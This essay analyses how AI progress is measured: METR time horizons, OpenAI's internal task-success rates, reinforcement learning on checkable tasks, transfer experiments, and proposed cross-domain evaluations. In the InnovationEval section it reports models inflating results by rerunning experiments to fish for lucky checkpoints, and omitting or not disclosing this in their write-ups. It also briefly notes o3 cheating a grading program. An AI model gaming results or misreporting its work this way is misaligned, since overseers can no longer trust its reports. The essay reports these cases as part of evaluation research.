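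OpenAI's published rates provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, on the assumption that success falls with task length along the same kind of logistic curve METR uses. For this calculation, the two bands are represented by tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
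| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but it is very uncertain because it comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on. Changing the 46% to 44% would lower the 80% horizon to 9 minutes, and changing it to 48% would raise the horizon to 26. Results for tasks under an hour would make the estimate much more precise.

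Naam also argues that the horizon inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than benchmark results would imply. The table supports this at 80% success, where the horizon hardly changed. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling every five months and within the range METR has reported. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, although changes in what researchers delegate could have affected both rows.

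### Three replies to Naam

Naam's article lists three objections. The first is that the ECI may predict time horizons poorly. When the index came out, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, so a 33-fold gap amounts to roughly 25 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The conversion would have to be very inaccurate to be wrong by that much.

METR's direct measurements allow a comparison without the conversion. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a longest horizon of 27 hours, but at 50% success. Naam's 26.7 hours is meant to be an 80% horizon, for a model available in September. In METR's earlier data, 80% horizons were a tenth to a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which would put the best 80% horizon in November at 2.7 to 5.4 hours. That is 14 to 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The objection therefore seems right about the 133-fold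 gap, since most of it comes from the conversion, but a large gap remains without it.

The second reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect the comparison with the best model available, but it can't explain why OpenAI's agents fall short of what OpenAI's own benchmark scores predict. We also can't tell from public data whether Anthropic's agents do better at real tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's rate of unaided success. METR has assessed Anthropic's progress from the inside, but according to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

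The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to fix a method that can't work. METR, by contrast, bases most of its task lengths on people who succeeded. Impossible tasks especially affect an 80% horizon, because if more than a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

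OpenAI would need to have people attempt a sample of the failed tasks to find out how many were impossible. Based on the published rates, if a quarter of the tasks in both bands were impossible and we excluded them, the 80% horizon in the table would rise from 16 minutes to almost an hour. That would shrink a 33-fold gap to about ninefold.

A fourth explanation, which may be as important as these, is that the two horizons may measure different people's time. METR's task lengths come from people who were new to the task. OpenAI's are estimates of how long a person would take, and the same task will look much shorter if that person is a researcher who already knows the company's code. On a small set of fixes, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by that ratio would give a horizon of 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, which overlaps with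 the 2.7 to 5.4 hours estimated from METR's data. Nobody has checked whether the ratio holds at OpenAI.

ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in METR's human timings could also move its horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the 33-fold figure isn't a measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate. Agents do seem much less reliable on real research tasks than a reader of METR's chart would expect, but part of that difference arises because the two sides define success and count human time differently.

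### Bottlenecks outside software

There is less evidence from outside software, but a similar bottleneck can appear wherever AI speeds up one stage of work and people still have to do the next. In a laboratory, for example, AI might suggest ideas faster than anyone can test them.

Suppose a laboratory comes up with five ideas a month but can test only four. If AI helps its scientists come up with ten, the laboratory still tests four, and its backlog grows by six a month instead of one. Saving scientists time helps only if they can spend it on the experiments, and many experiments depend on equipment, money or the speed at which cells grow.

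A longer list of ideas can still be useful. If the scientists can tell which four of the ten are most promising, they will learn more from the same number of experiments. They will gain much less if AI mostly supplies ideas that only sound plausible, because someone has to spend time weeding them out. You can't tell which of these is happening from the size of the backlog.

Even in mathematics, where no laboratory is needed, AI can produce results faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results, many with formal versions that a computer can verify. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can often find such an error by reading closely or running a proof checker, whereas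 a biologist may need months in the laboratory to discover that a hypothesis is wrong.

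## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work

Models have become much better at coding and mathematics largely by practising on problems that a program can mark quickly. Someone who runs a school or a design studio will want to know whether this practice also improves a model's work on tasks that no program can mark. Researchers call it "transfer" when training in one domain improves performance in another.

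### How a model learns from automatic checks

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge and lets it attempt almost any written task. Reinforcement learning comes next. In its simplest form, a training program gives the model a maths problem with a known answer and has it write several solutions, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A checking program then scores each solution 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

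The training program then compares each mark with the average for that problem. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution scores 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the word choices in the two right solutions slightly more likely and those in the other six slightly less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If the model tends to check its arithmetic in the right solutions, it will gradually do so more often.

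If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Companies therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Coding and mathematics suit this method well. Contests, textbooks and software projects supply many problems that come with answers or tests. Checking an attempt usually takes seconds, so a model can make millions of them. The grades are also mostly right, although a model can cheat a grading program, as o3 did.

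Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when a scientist chooses a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A business plan may take a year to succeed or fail. Even then, there is only one result from which to judge a hundred decisions, and luck may have affected it more than any of them did.

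### Rubrics and other substitutes

When no program can grade the work, a second language model can grade it against a rubric. For a letter of legal advice, an expert might write ten requirements, and the grading model would check each one. Training then works as before, with a score out of ten instead of 1 or 0. Companies can also ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model to predict their choices.

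If the grader's mistakes are random, they mostly slow down learning. Suppose a grader picks the better of two letters 80% of the time and its mistakes are random. It still rewards good habits more often than it penalizes them, so the model improves with enough practice.

Consistent grading mistakes are more dangerous than inconsistent ones, because the model learns them. Suppose a rubric gives a mark for every risk an advice letter mentions. A short letter about the two risks that matter to the client gets two marks, and a rambling one that lists nine gets nine. Training on this rubric will produce rambling letters, and scores will rise while clients find the advice less and less useful.

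A grader can also miss an error that nobody foresaw. In Surge AI's question about the sale of Anna's condo, a grading model could easily overlook that an answer doesn't warn about the 2027 deadline, unless a tax expert had included that warning in the rubric. Experts have to anticipate such omissions for each new task, which makes good rubrics expensive.

The writer Benjamin Todd is more optimistic. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that tasks are checkable to different degrees, and that standard training methods still work on the less checkable ones but take longer. This seems right when grading errors are random or feedback is slow. The argument is weaker when the errors are consistent, because more training against a bad rubric makes a model better at satisfying that rubric.

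### Transfer or separate training data

A model might get better at tax work because coding practice taught it to keep track of a long calculation and look for contradictions, or because its developer bought ten thousand tax assignments with rubrics. A tax benchmark would show the same improvement in both cases.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about work that nobody has trained models to do. The manager of a small cemetery, for example, has to reconcile old plot records, deal with grieving families and plan where to dig next. Probably no one sells training data for this job. If coding skills transfer widely, models should still get better at it soon after they get better at coding. If progress depends on separate data for each domain, that improvement could take years, even while models improve rapidly in law and banking, where customers pay more.

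If gains on checkable tasks transfer to other work, scores should rise in many domains at about the same time, rather than one by one as companies buy training data for each domain. However, most occupations, unlike banking, have no good agent benchmark.

Both explanations can be partly true. Coding practice might teach a model most of what it needs for tax work, with a few hundred tax assignments supplying the rest. Investors who valued Mercor at $20 billion presumably expect AI companies to keep buying expert data, which would make little sense if coding practice were enough for everything. But AI companies might buy the data only to reach a professional standard a year sooner.

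### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can separate the two explanations by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) began by comparing more than 20 open models that did very well on mathematics benchmarks. It tested them on other reasoning tasks, including science questions, coding, planning and logic, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering conversational questions.

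The Transferability Index divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. If a model improved by 20% in mathematics and 5% elsewhere, its index would be 25%. A negative index means the model got worse elsewhere. The gains carried over to other domains in some models but not in others.

That comparison can't show what caused the difference, because the models had different developers, training data and training methods. Huan and colleagues therefore trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One learned by imitating worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while imitation often damaged the model's general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement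 learning did.

This is encouraging for transfer, since reinforcement learning drove much of the recent progress in coding. It also shows that training a model on mathematics can help or harm its other skills, depending on the training method.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared more domains. Its training set had about 92,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a process will produce) and questions about tables. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested how training in each domain affected performance in the others.

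The model improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when it was trained on other domains, but it improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when it was trained on those domains directly. Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, coding and science appear often in the text used to train models before reinforcement learning begins. Training on other domains may therefore bring out abilities the model has already learned from that text, and help much less where it has learned little.

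If larger models behave the same way, training on coding should improve their performance in law and medicine more than you would expect from how different those fields are from coding, because people have written so much about both fields. It should help less with the parts of a job that people rarely write down, such as how a good manager calms an angry client.

In the same experiment, choosing problems by difficulty improved results within the training domain but reduced transfer to others. A company that picks its training problems to get the highest coding score might therefore give up some improvement in other domains.

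Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and larger models might transfer more. Outsiders can't settle this by testing finished products, because they would need to control the training. Another limitation is that a program can mark the answers in all six of Cheng and colleagues' domains. Transfer from mathematics to science questions is real, but transfer to editing a newsletter, which a program can't mark, is a bigger step.

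### Why good models tend to be good at everything

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Epoch can summarise so many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some people take this correlation as evidence of transfer, and it seems natural to conclude that models have a general ability that practice at coding strengthens.

Statisticians describe such a pattern with a common factor. A simple version is:

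Score of model m in domain d = a_d + w_d × G_m + s_md

G is the common factor, a single number for each model. The weight w is how strongly a domain depends on G, a is the domain's starting level, and s is what is particular to that model in that domain. If the s values are small, G predicts most of a model's scores. But we can't tell from the formula why one model has a higher G than another.

In this invented example, practice in one domain does nothing for the others. Three companies with different budgets each spend a third of their training money on coding, a third on tax and a third on design:

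| Budget | Coding | Tax | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Large | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The scores correlate perfectly even though there is no transfer. G here is the size of the budget. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both increase with age, although neither causes the other.

A company that spent its whole large budget on coding would show whether gains in coding carry over to other work. Its model might score 90% on coding and close to zero on tax if they didn't, while strong transfer would raise the tax score too. But the leading companies all train on a bit of everything, so there are almost no such models to study. Newer models also tend to have more computing power and better data behind them than older ones, which raises all their scores together.

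The correlation is still useful. If a new model from a leading company does well on thirty benchmarks, it will probably do well on the thirty-first, as long as companies have treated that domain much like the others. The prediction is least reliable for work that nobody has trained for or tested. Chess programs are an extreme case, with training so narrow that the pattern doesn't hold at all.

### Messy tasks that a program can still mark

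Evidence about judgement has to come from tasks that are less tidy than maths problems. In the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa and colleagues rated many of their tasks for "messiness" on 16 properties. A task got a point if, for example, a mistake was irreversible, the environment changed while the agent worked, or the agent could run out of a limited resource.

Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, with success rates about eight percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. But when the researchers split the tasks into messier and less messy halves, success rates had risen at a similar pace in both.

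This is good evidence against the idea that AI progress stops when tasks get messy, but the range of messiness was narrow. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas the paper estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A program could also mark the results, even when the work was messy, so the comparison isn't evidence about work where the standard of success is a matter of judgement.

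### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Press accounts of the evaluation designs differ. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, writes that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The rating and the lack of usable designs could both be true if the bar was a competent design and METR only wanted to use excellent ones. In that case, models had improved noticeably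 but still produced nothing METR would use.

There are only a few such tasks, which makes the speed of improvement hard to estimate. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that they are much harder to study and especially to quantify. METR's other recent work shows the same imbalance. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which had a chance to edit METR's text.

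Results on the philosophical arguments go back further. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 in September. Todd describes it as more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, assembled by the nonprofit Redwood Research. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark measures how well their scores agree. Models have improved steadily since 2023, and if that trend continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

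LMCA is better evidence of transfer than most benchmarks, because rating philosophical arguments makes little money and companies therefore have less reason to buy training data for it. But AI companies employ people who care about AI safety, and they may train models to reason about it. The dataset also makes a judgement task nearly checkable, since a program can compare a model's scores with the experts' scores. Recognising a good argument is also easier than coming up with one.

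### Progress elsewhere

Todd argues more broadly that it's hard to find any kind of task where AI isn't improving quickly. One benchmark tries to measure research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems and experiments, by how little computing power a model needs to reach a given result. Progress on it sped up around the beginning of 2026. On the company Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any tasks in March, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd links the two legal figures to different leaderboard pages, one labelled as the first version, so the tasks may have changed in between.

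Todd also cites market evidence. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, compared with almost nothing in 2023. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

Some of this evidence is only loosely related to professional quality. A reader who prefers an AI-written paragraph might not finish an AI-written novel, and a law firm can spend more on software before it knows how well the software works. Together, though, these examples make it hard to argue that progress is confined to coding and mathematics.

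Rising scores in law and finance are evidence of progress outside coding, but much weaker evidence that coding practice caused it. AI companies have the most reason to buy expert tasks and rubrics in these fields. Todd believes that models do generalise from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones, but legal scores would also rise if developers had trained on legal work. The cause hardly matters to a law firm choosing a model, though fields without wealthy customers might not improve unless gains carry over from other work.

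### What AI's success in mathematics adds

Mathematics shows how far AI can progress on checkable tasks. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) traces this progress from 2023, when models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It also produced hundreds of other important results that experts had sought for decades.

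These results show that models can do more than repeat what they have memorised, since nobody had a proof for them to remember. This rules out one popular explanation of the gap between benchmarks and jobs. Historical ciphers are another example of models going beyond memorisation. According to AFP, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of them in autumn 2026, including a letter from 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals.

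Proofs and ciphers both give the solver clear feedback. A wrong step invalidates a proof, and a wrong key to a cipher usually produces gibberish. A solver can therefore try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones without asking anybody. Deciphering an old letter is messier than a contest problem because it takes some historical knowledge and tolerance for spelling mistakes, but the right key still produces readable text. An adviser working on a client's business plan gets no such clear sign that the plan is right.

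Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics where checking matters most, such as finding counterexamples. The reply is that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord describes, so they may matter less than people thought.

### Patel's argument about AI research

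Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and other subjects, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The argument is that if models can do AI research, they could find better ways of learning, and those methods would then make models better at everything else. This could happen even if coding skills don't transfer directly to law or teaching.

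Patel thinks AI research, more than mathematics as a whole, resembles the part of mathematics that AI is good at. Mathematicians want theories that help people understand, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a list of proved conjectures. AI companies mostly want any recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why it works. A persistent system that combines ideas from neighbouring fields could find many such recipes. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers had already recognised that attention, its main ingredient, was useful.

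Patel also cites METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This supports the first step of the argument, that AI already speeds up AI research. It is weaker support for the claim that AI can choose the research directions itself, because someone must first define the well-scoped tasks.

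In a later reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. Patel calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel and the sceptics therefore agree on much of what today's models can't do, but disagree about how soon AI research will remove those limits.

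### Tests of AI research from start to finish

Epoch tested a central part of this argument with InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, were each asked to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

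The task has a measurable goal, so by Patel's reasoning it should suit AI. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the gain it counted was 15% of SDPO's. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments. Training is partly random, so one run may score higher than another by luck. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

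Even with a measurable goal, the agents had to choose a promising idea, decide when to abandon a bad one and judge whether an improvement was real, and somebody at Epoch had to check each claim by hand. This supports the view that research includes judgement tasks even when its result is a number.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, so the models were limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as their ability to come up with them.

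The comparison set a high bar for the models because Epoch picked a human project that had worked, and many human research projects don't. An ordinary researcher with the same 3,000 hours of computing might also have failed to invent SDPO. The test has used only one human innovation so far, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. The results are evidence against the claim that AI could already do this research alone in autumn 2026, but they are weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

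In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used human judges instead of a score. They gave agents two questions from unpublished research, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, failed in the same ways.

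The study comes from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. According to the newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), CRUX members recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. People who have spent months on a question may be too attached to their own approach to judge another one fairly, but they are also the most likely to notice when a paper has missed the point. Two papers are too few to tell how often either happens.

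Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents try to improve a measured result without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best all resembled published ones. But some models were much better than others at choosing experiments, carrying them out carefully and interpreting noisy results, which are skills that AI research needs beyond coding.

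## Measurements that would show progress spreading beyond coding

The results so far fit three accounts of AI progress. Progress may be narrow, with fast gains in coding and mathematics and slow ones elsewhere. It may be broad because what models learn from coding transfers to other work. Or it may be broad because companies train models separately in one domain after another. These accounts predict different results for six measurements:

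| Measurement | Narrow progress | Broad through transfer | Broad through separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon in each domain | Short in coding and mathematics, long elsewhere | Short in most domains over the same period | Short where companies have bought training data, starting at different dates |
| Weakest domain beside the average | Average rises, weakest hardly moves | Both rise | Weakest stays flat until companies train for it, then jumps |
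| New private tasks outside coding | Little improvement | Improvement even on unfamiliar kinds of task | Improvement mainly on familiar kinds of task |
| Domains with no practice data for sale | Little improvement | Improvement soon after coding improves | Little improvement |
| Whole jobs that practitioners accept | More in software | More in most occupations | More in occupations with plenty of training data |
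| Tasks a model completes at least 80% of the time | More in coding | More in most domains | More in trained domains |

Telling all three accounts apart requires at least two of these measurements. For example, performance in a domain with no practice data for sale would stay flat if progress were narrow, but also if progress in each domain depended on separate training. Doubling times in law and finance, where companies do buy such data, would distinguish these two accounts.

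### One scale for every domain

METR's 2025 comparison of domains had to rely on published scores and estimated human times. A study designed to compare domains would time paid practitioners in each domain as they did a set of tasks, run each major model on the same tasks, and report every domain separately. Human working time is a convenient common unit because it can measure both a paralegal's tasks and a programmer's.

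The results need to be available task by task, because METR found that assuming a slope can distort the trend. On the programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench, the assumed slope made the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini appear much longer than those of earlier models, when it was only somewhat longer.

Human time also has to predict how difficult tasks are for models. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that researchers in any new domain should check whether the tasks represent real work, whether a single number for difficulty and another for ability describe the results well, and whether human time means the same thing from task to task. Researchers should then check whether human time predicts success, and whether equal increases in the horizon mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best unit for robotics. Other units can also fail to predict success. In a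 benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest attempt so far to measure success across occupations, shows what can go wrong with the unit of measurement. It tested 41 language models on written examples of 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database of occupations. People with experience in the relevant job rated each response from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A 7 meant that the manager could use the response without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

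Across all models, 60% of responses scored at least 7. Success rates by job family ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks covered only the parts of the job that involve text. These figures combine older and newer models, so they don't show how quickly performance improved. But the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025, and newer models had improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

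Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's trend for software, mostly because task length had less effect on success in the Mertens data. Doubling a task's length lowered the odds of success by about 8%, compared with about 45% on METR's tasks. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over 15 months multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6. If each doubling of length lowers the odds by 8%, that rise equals more than five doublings. If each doubling lowered them by 45%, as on METR's tasks, the same rise would equal three-quarters of one doubling, which gives a doubling time of about 20 months.

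On the same flat curve, the average model in the study has a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, although the best models of 2025 had horizons of a few hours on METR's tasks. METR would have excluded such data from its cross-domain comparison, which left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success by less than about 22%.

A report on each domain should therefore give success rates at fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes, an hour and a day, along with the slope. A doubling time is useful only where the slope is steep enough. Without the slope, a reader could conclude from the 2.7-month figure that office work was overtaking coding, or from the 20-month figure that it was far behind.

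### The weakest domain beside the average

An average score can rise for years while one necessary skill stays poor. METR points out that when AI could automate a whole field probably depends on the last skills it acquires, so finding out which skills are hardest and how fast they are improving is especially important. Stanford HAI gives an extreme example of uneven ability. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

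Publishing the weakest domain's score next to the average would show this kind of unevenness, but the lowest of several noisy scores is partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in each of ten domains, with 50 tasks per domain. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 39%. The next model will probably score higher in that domain even if it is no more capable, so it will seem to be catching up there. To avoid this, evaluators can use half the tasks to find the weakest domain and publish its score on the other half.

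They also need to fix the list of domains in advance. Otherwise, anyone could raise the minimum by dropping the lowest domain, or keep it near zero by adding physical work. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI, so a minimum that included housework wouldn't measure AI's progress in office work. Choosing office occupations at random, in proportion to employment, would make the list harder to manipulate.

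### New tasks and neglected domains

Private tasks written after a model's release can't be in its training data. Suppose a model comes out in March, and in April twenty bookkeepers each write three tasks based on jobs they have just finished. Evaluators give the 60 tasks to the new model and its predecessor from a year earlier. If the old model completes 30% and the new one 45%, memorised answers can't explain the 15-point gain. If the same two models were 35 points apart on a public bookkeeping benchmark, about 20 of those points didn't carry over to new work.

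Running the old model again on the new tasks is essential because those tasks might be harder. It also helps interpret results like Astra's lower score on recent software flaws, where it was hard to tell whether the recent flaws were harder or the model had memorized older ones.

Tasks do not stay private for long if evaluators send them to a company's servers, so evaluators can either use each task only once or get the company to agree not to keep the data. Stanford HAI describes a stricter proposal for supervised tests in a secure environment, with a steady supply of new questions and a delay before anyone sees the results. New questions also contain mistakes, and people have had less time to find them. Statistical screening can help by flagging questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. In the best case Stanford HAI reports, 84% of the questions one such method flagged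 were faulty.

If an AI company buys thousands of bookkeeping exercises to train a model, the model will do well on new bookkeeping tasks even though it can't have memorized the answers. To test whether skills transfer, evaluators need work that nobody has trained models to do, such as running a small cemetery, scheduling a village hall or keeping a boatyard's maintenance records. They could pick occupations at random, ask the main data suppliers which ones they sell training data for, and discard those. Suppliers may refuse to answer, and AI companies can make their own data, so evaluators will probably still include some occupations that models have been trained on.

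The list of work to test should include both well-documented and poorly documented work. The experiments on small Qwen models suggested that training transfers best to subjects well covered in the model's earlier training data. A model might therefore improve at cataloguing a museum's collection, which has manuals and published examples, but not at boatyard work, which has few. The list also has to stay secret and change each year, because a well-known test of boatyard work would give companies a reason to buy training data for it.

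A critic of METR's chart, replying to readers of the newsletter Transformer, argues that similar trends on many benchmarks show little when annotators guessed many of the human times and AI companies "are aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". This is a good argument against treating the common trend as proof that progress in one domain carries over to others. It is a weaker argument against broad progress, because if companies can raise scores in mathematics, science and computer use by training for each, they may be able to do the same for law and tax. The boatyard would still have to wait until companies trained models for its kind of work.

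### Accepted work and repeated success

An employer cares most about whether finished work is acceptable. Evaluators could test this by collecting 100 recent jobs from a design studio or a tax office and having both a professional and an AI agent do each one, with the same files and the same chance to ask questions. The people who normally approve such work would see one version of each job, without knowing who produced it, and accept it or send it back. Evaluators should then compare the AI agent's acceptance rate with the professionals', because reviewers reject human work too, as the software maintainers in METR's study did.

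Reviewers may recognise AI writing from its style, so they should also guess whether a person or an AI did each job. If they guess correctly 90% of the time, the test isn't blind. Some mistakes only come out later, as when an inspector questions a tax return, so evaluators should recheck a sample of the accepted work after six months.

Mertens and colleagues covered far more occupations than such a trial could, but their reviewers read a written answer and imagined how a manager would react. Even under those conditions, there was already a large gap between accepting work and being satisfied with it. Reviewers found 60% of responses usable as delivered, while 49.7% matched an average worker and 27% were better. On Surge AI's tax assignments, which are whole jobs, the best pass rate is only 10.8%. The tasks, models and pass marks all differ, so we can't say how much of the difference in results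 comes from using whole jobs. A trial that used both whole jobs and smaller tasks from the same occupation could measure that.

A model whose work is accepted on one attempt may still be unreliable. METR's 80% horizons aren't a separate measure of reliability. METR (2026) notes that, because of how the curve fits the data, a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time. Counting successes on tasks of a fixed length avoids this problem.

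An evaluation has to cover enough tasks. If a model's true success rate were exactly 80%, it would complete 14 unrelated tasks in a row about 4% of the time, so 14 successes out of 14 are reasonable evidence of a rate above 80%. Repeating each task shows whether the model's failures are predictable, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate on that task. A model with a 70% chance of success will complete a task at least eight times out of ten about 38% of the time, so an evaluator could easily list that task as reliable.

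### How many tasks a domain needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a domain's 50% time horizon doubles every 4 months, like coding, or every 12 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow eightfold in the first case and twofold in the second. That is three doublings against one, a difference of two. They test the best model at the start of the year and the best model at the end, using new tasks each time. The number of tasks they need in each round is roughly:

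n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (b² × v × d²)

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The slope b is how much each doubling of task length changes the log odds of success, which is about 0.6 on METR's tasks. The difference to detect, d, is two doublings. The term v is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success on a task. The value of p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and falls to zero for tasks the model always passes or always fails, which give little information about its horizon. If the tasks are close to the model's horizon, v is about 0.2.

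With these values, n is about 55. The calculation assumes that the slope is known and the tasks are unrelated, and it counts one result per task. Extra attempts at the same task add little because a model usually gets the same result each time, so Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives repeated runs less weight. Trying 55 tasks once each is therefore much better than trying 11 tasks five times each.

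Less favourable assumptions raise the number quickly:

| Assumptions | Tasks per domain in each round |
|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks, slope of 0.6 | 55 |
| Related tasks in groups of three | 110 |
| Related tasks and uncertain human times | 140 |
| Unrelated tasks, slope of 0.3 | 220 |
| Unrelated tasks, slope of 0.08 | 3,000 |

METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, or about three per family. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the number of tasks needed doubles. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of METR's horizons by 14%, which raises the number of tasks needed by another 30%. Mertens and colleagues' data imply a slope of 0.08. In a domain with a slope like that, researchers would do better to compare success rates directly.

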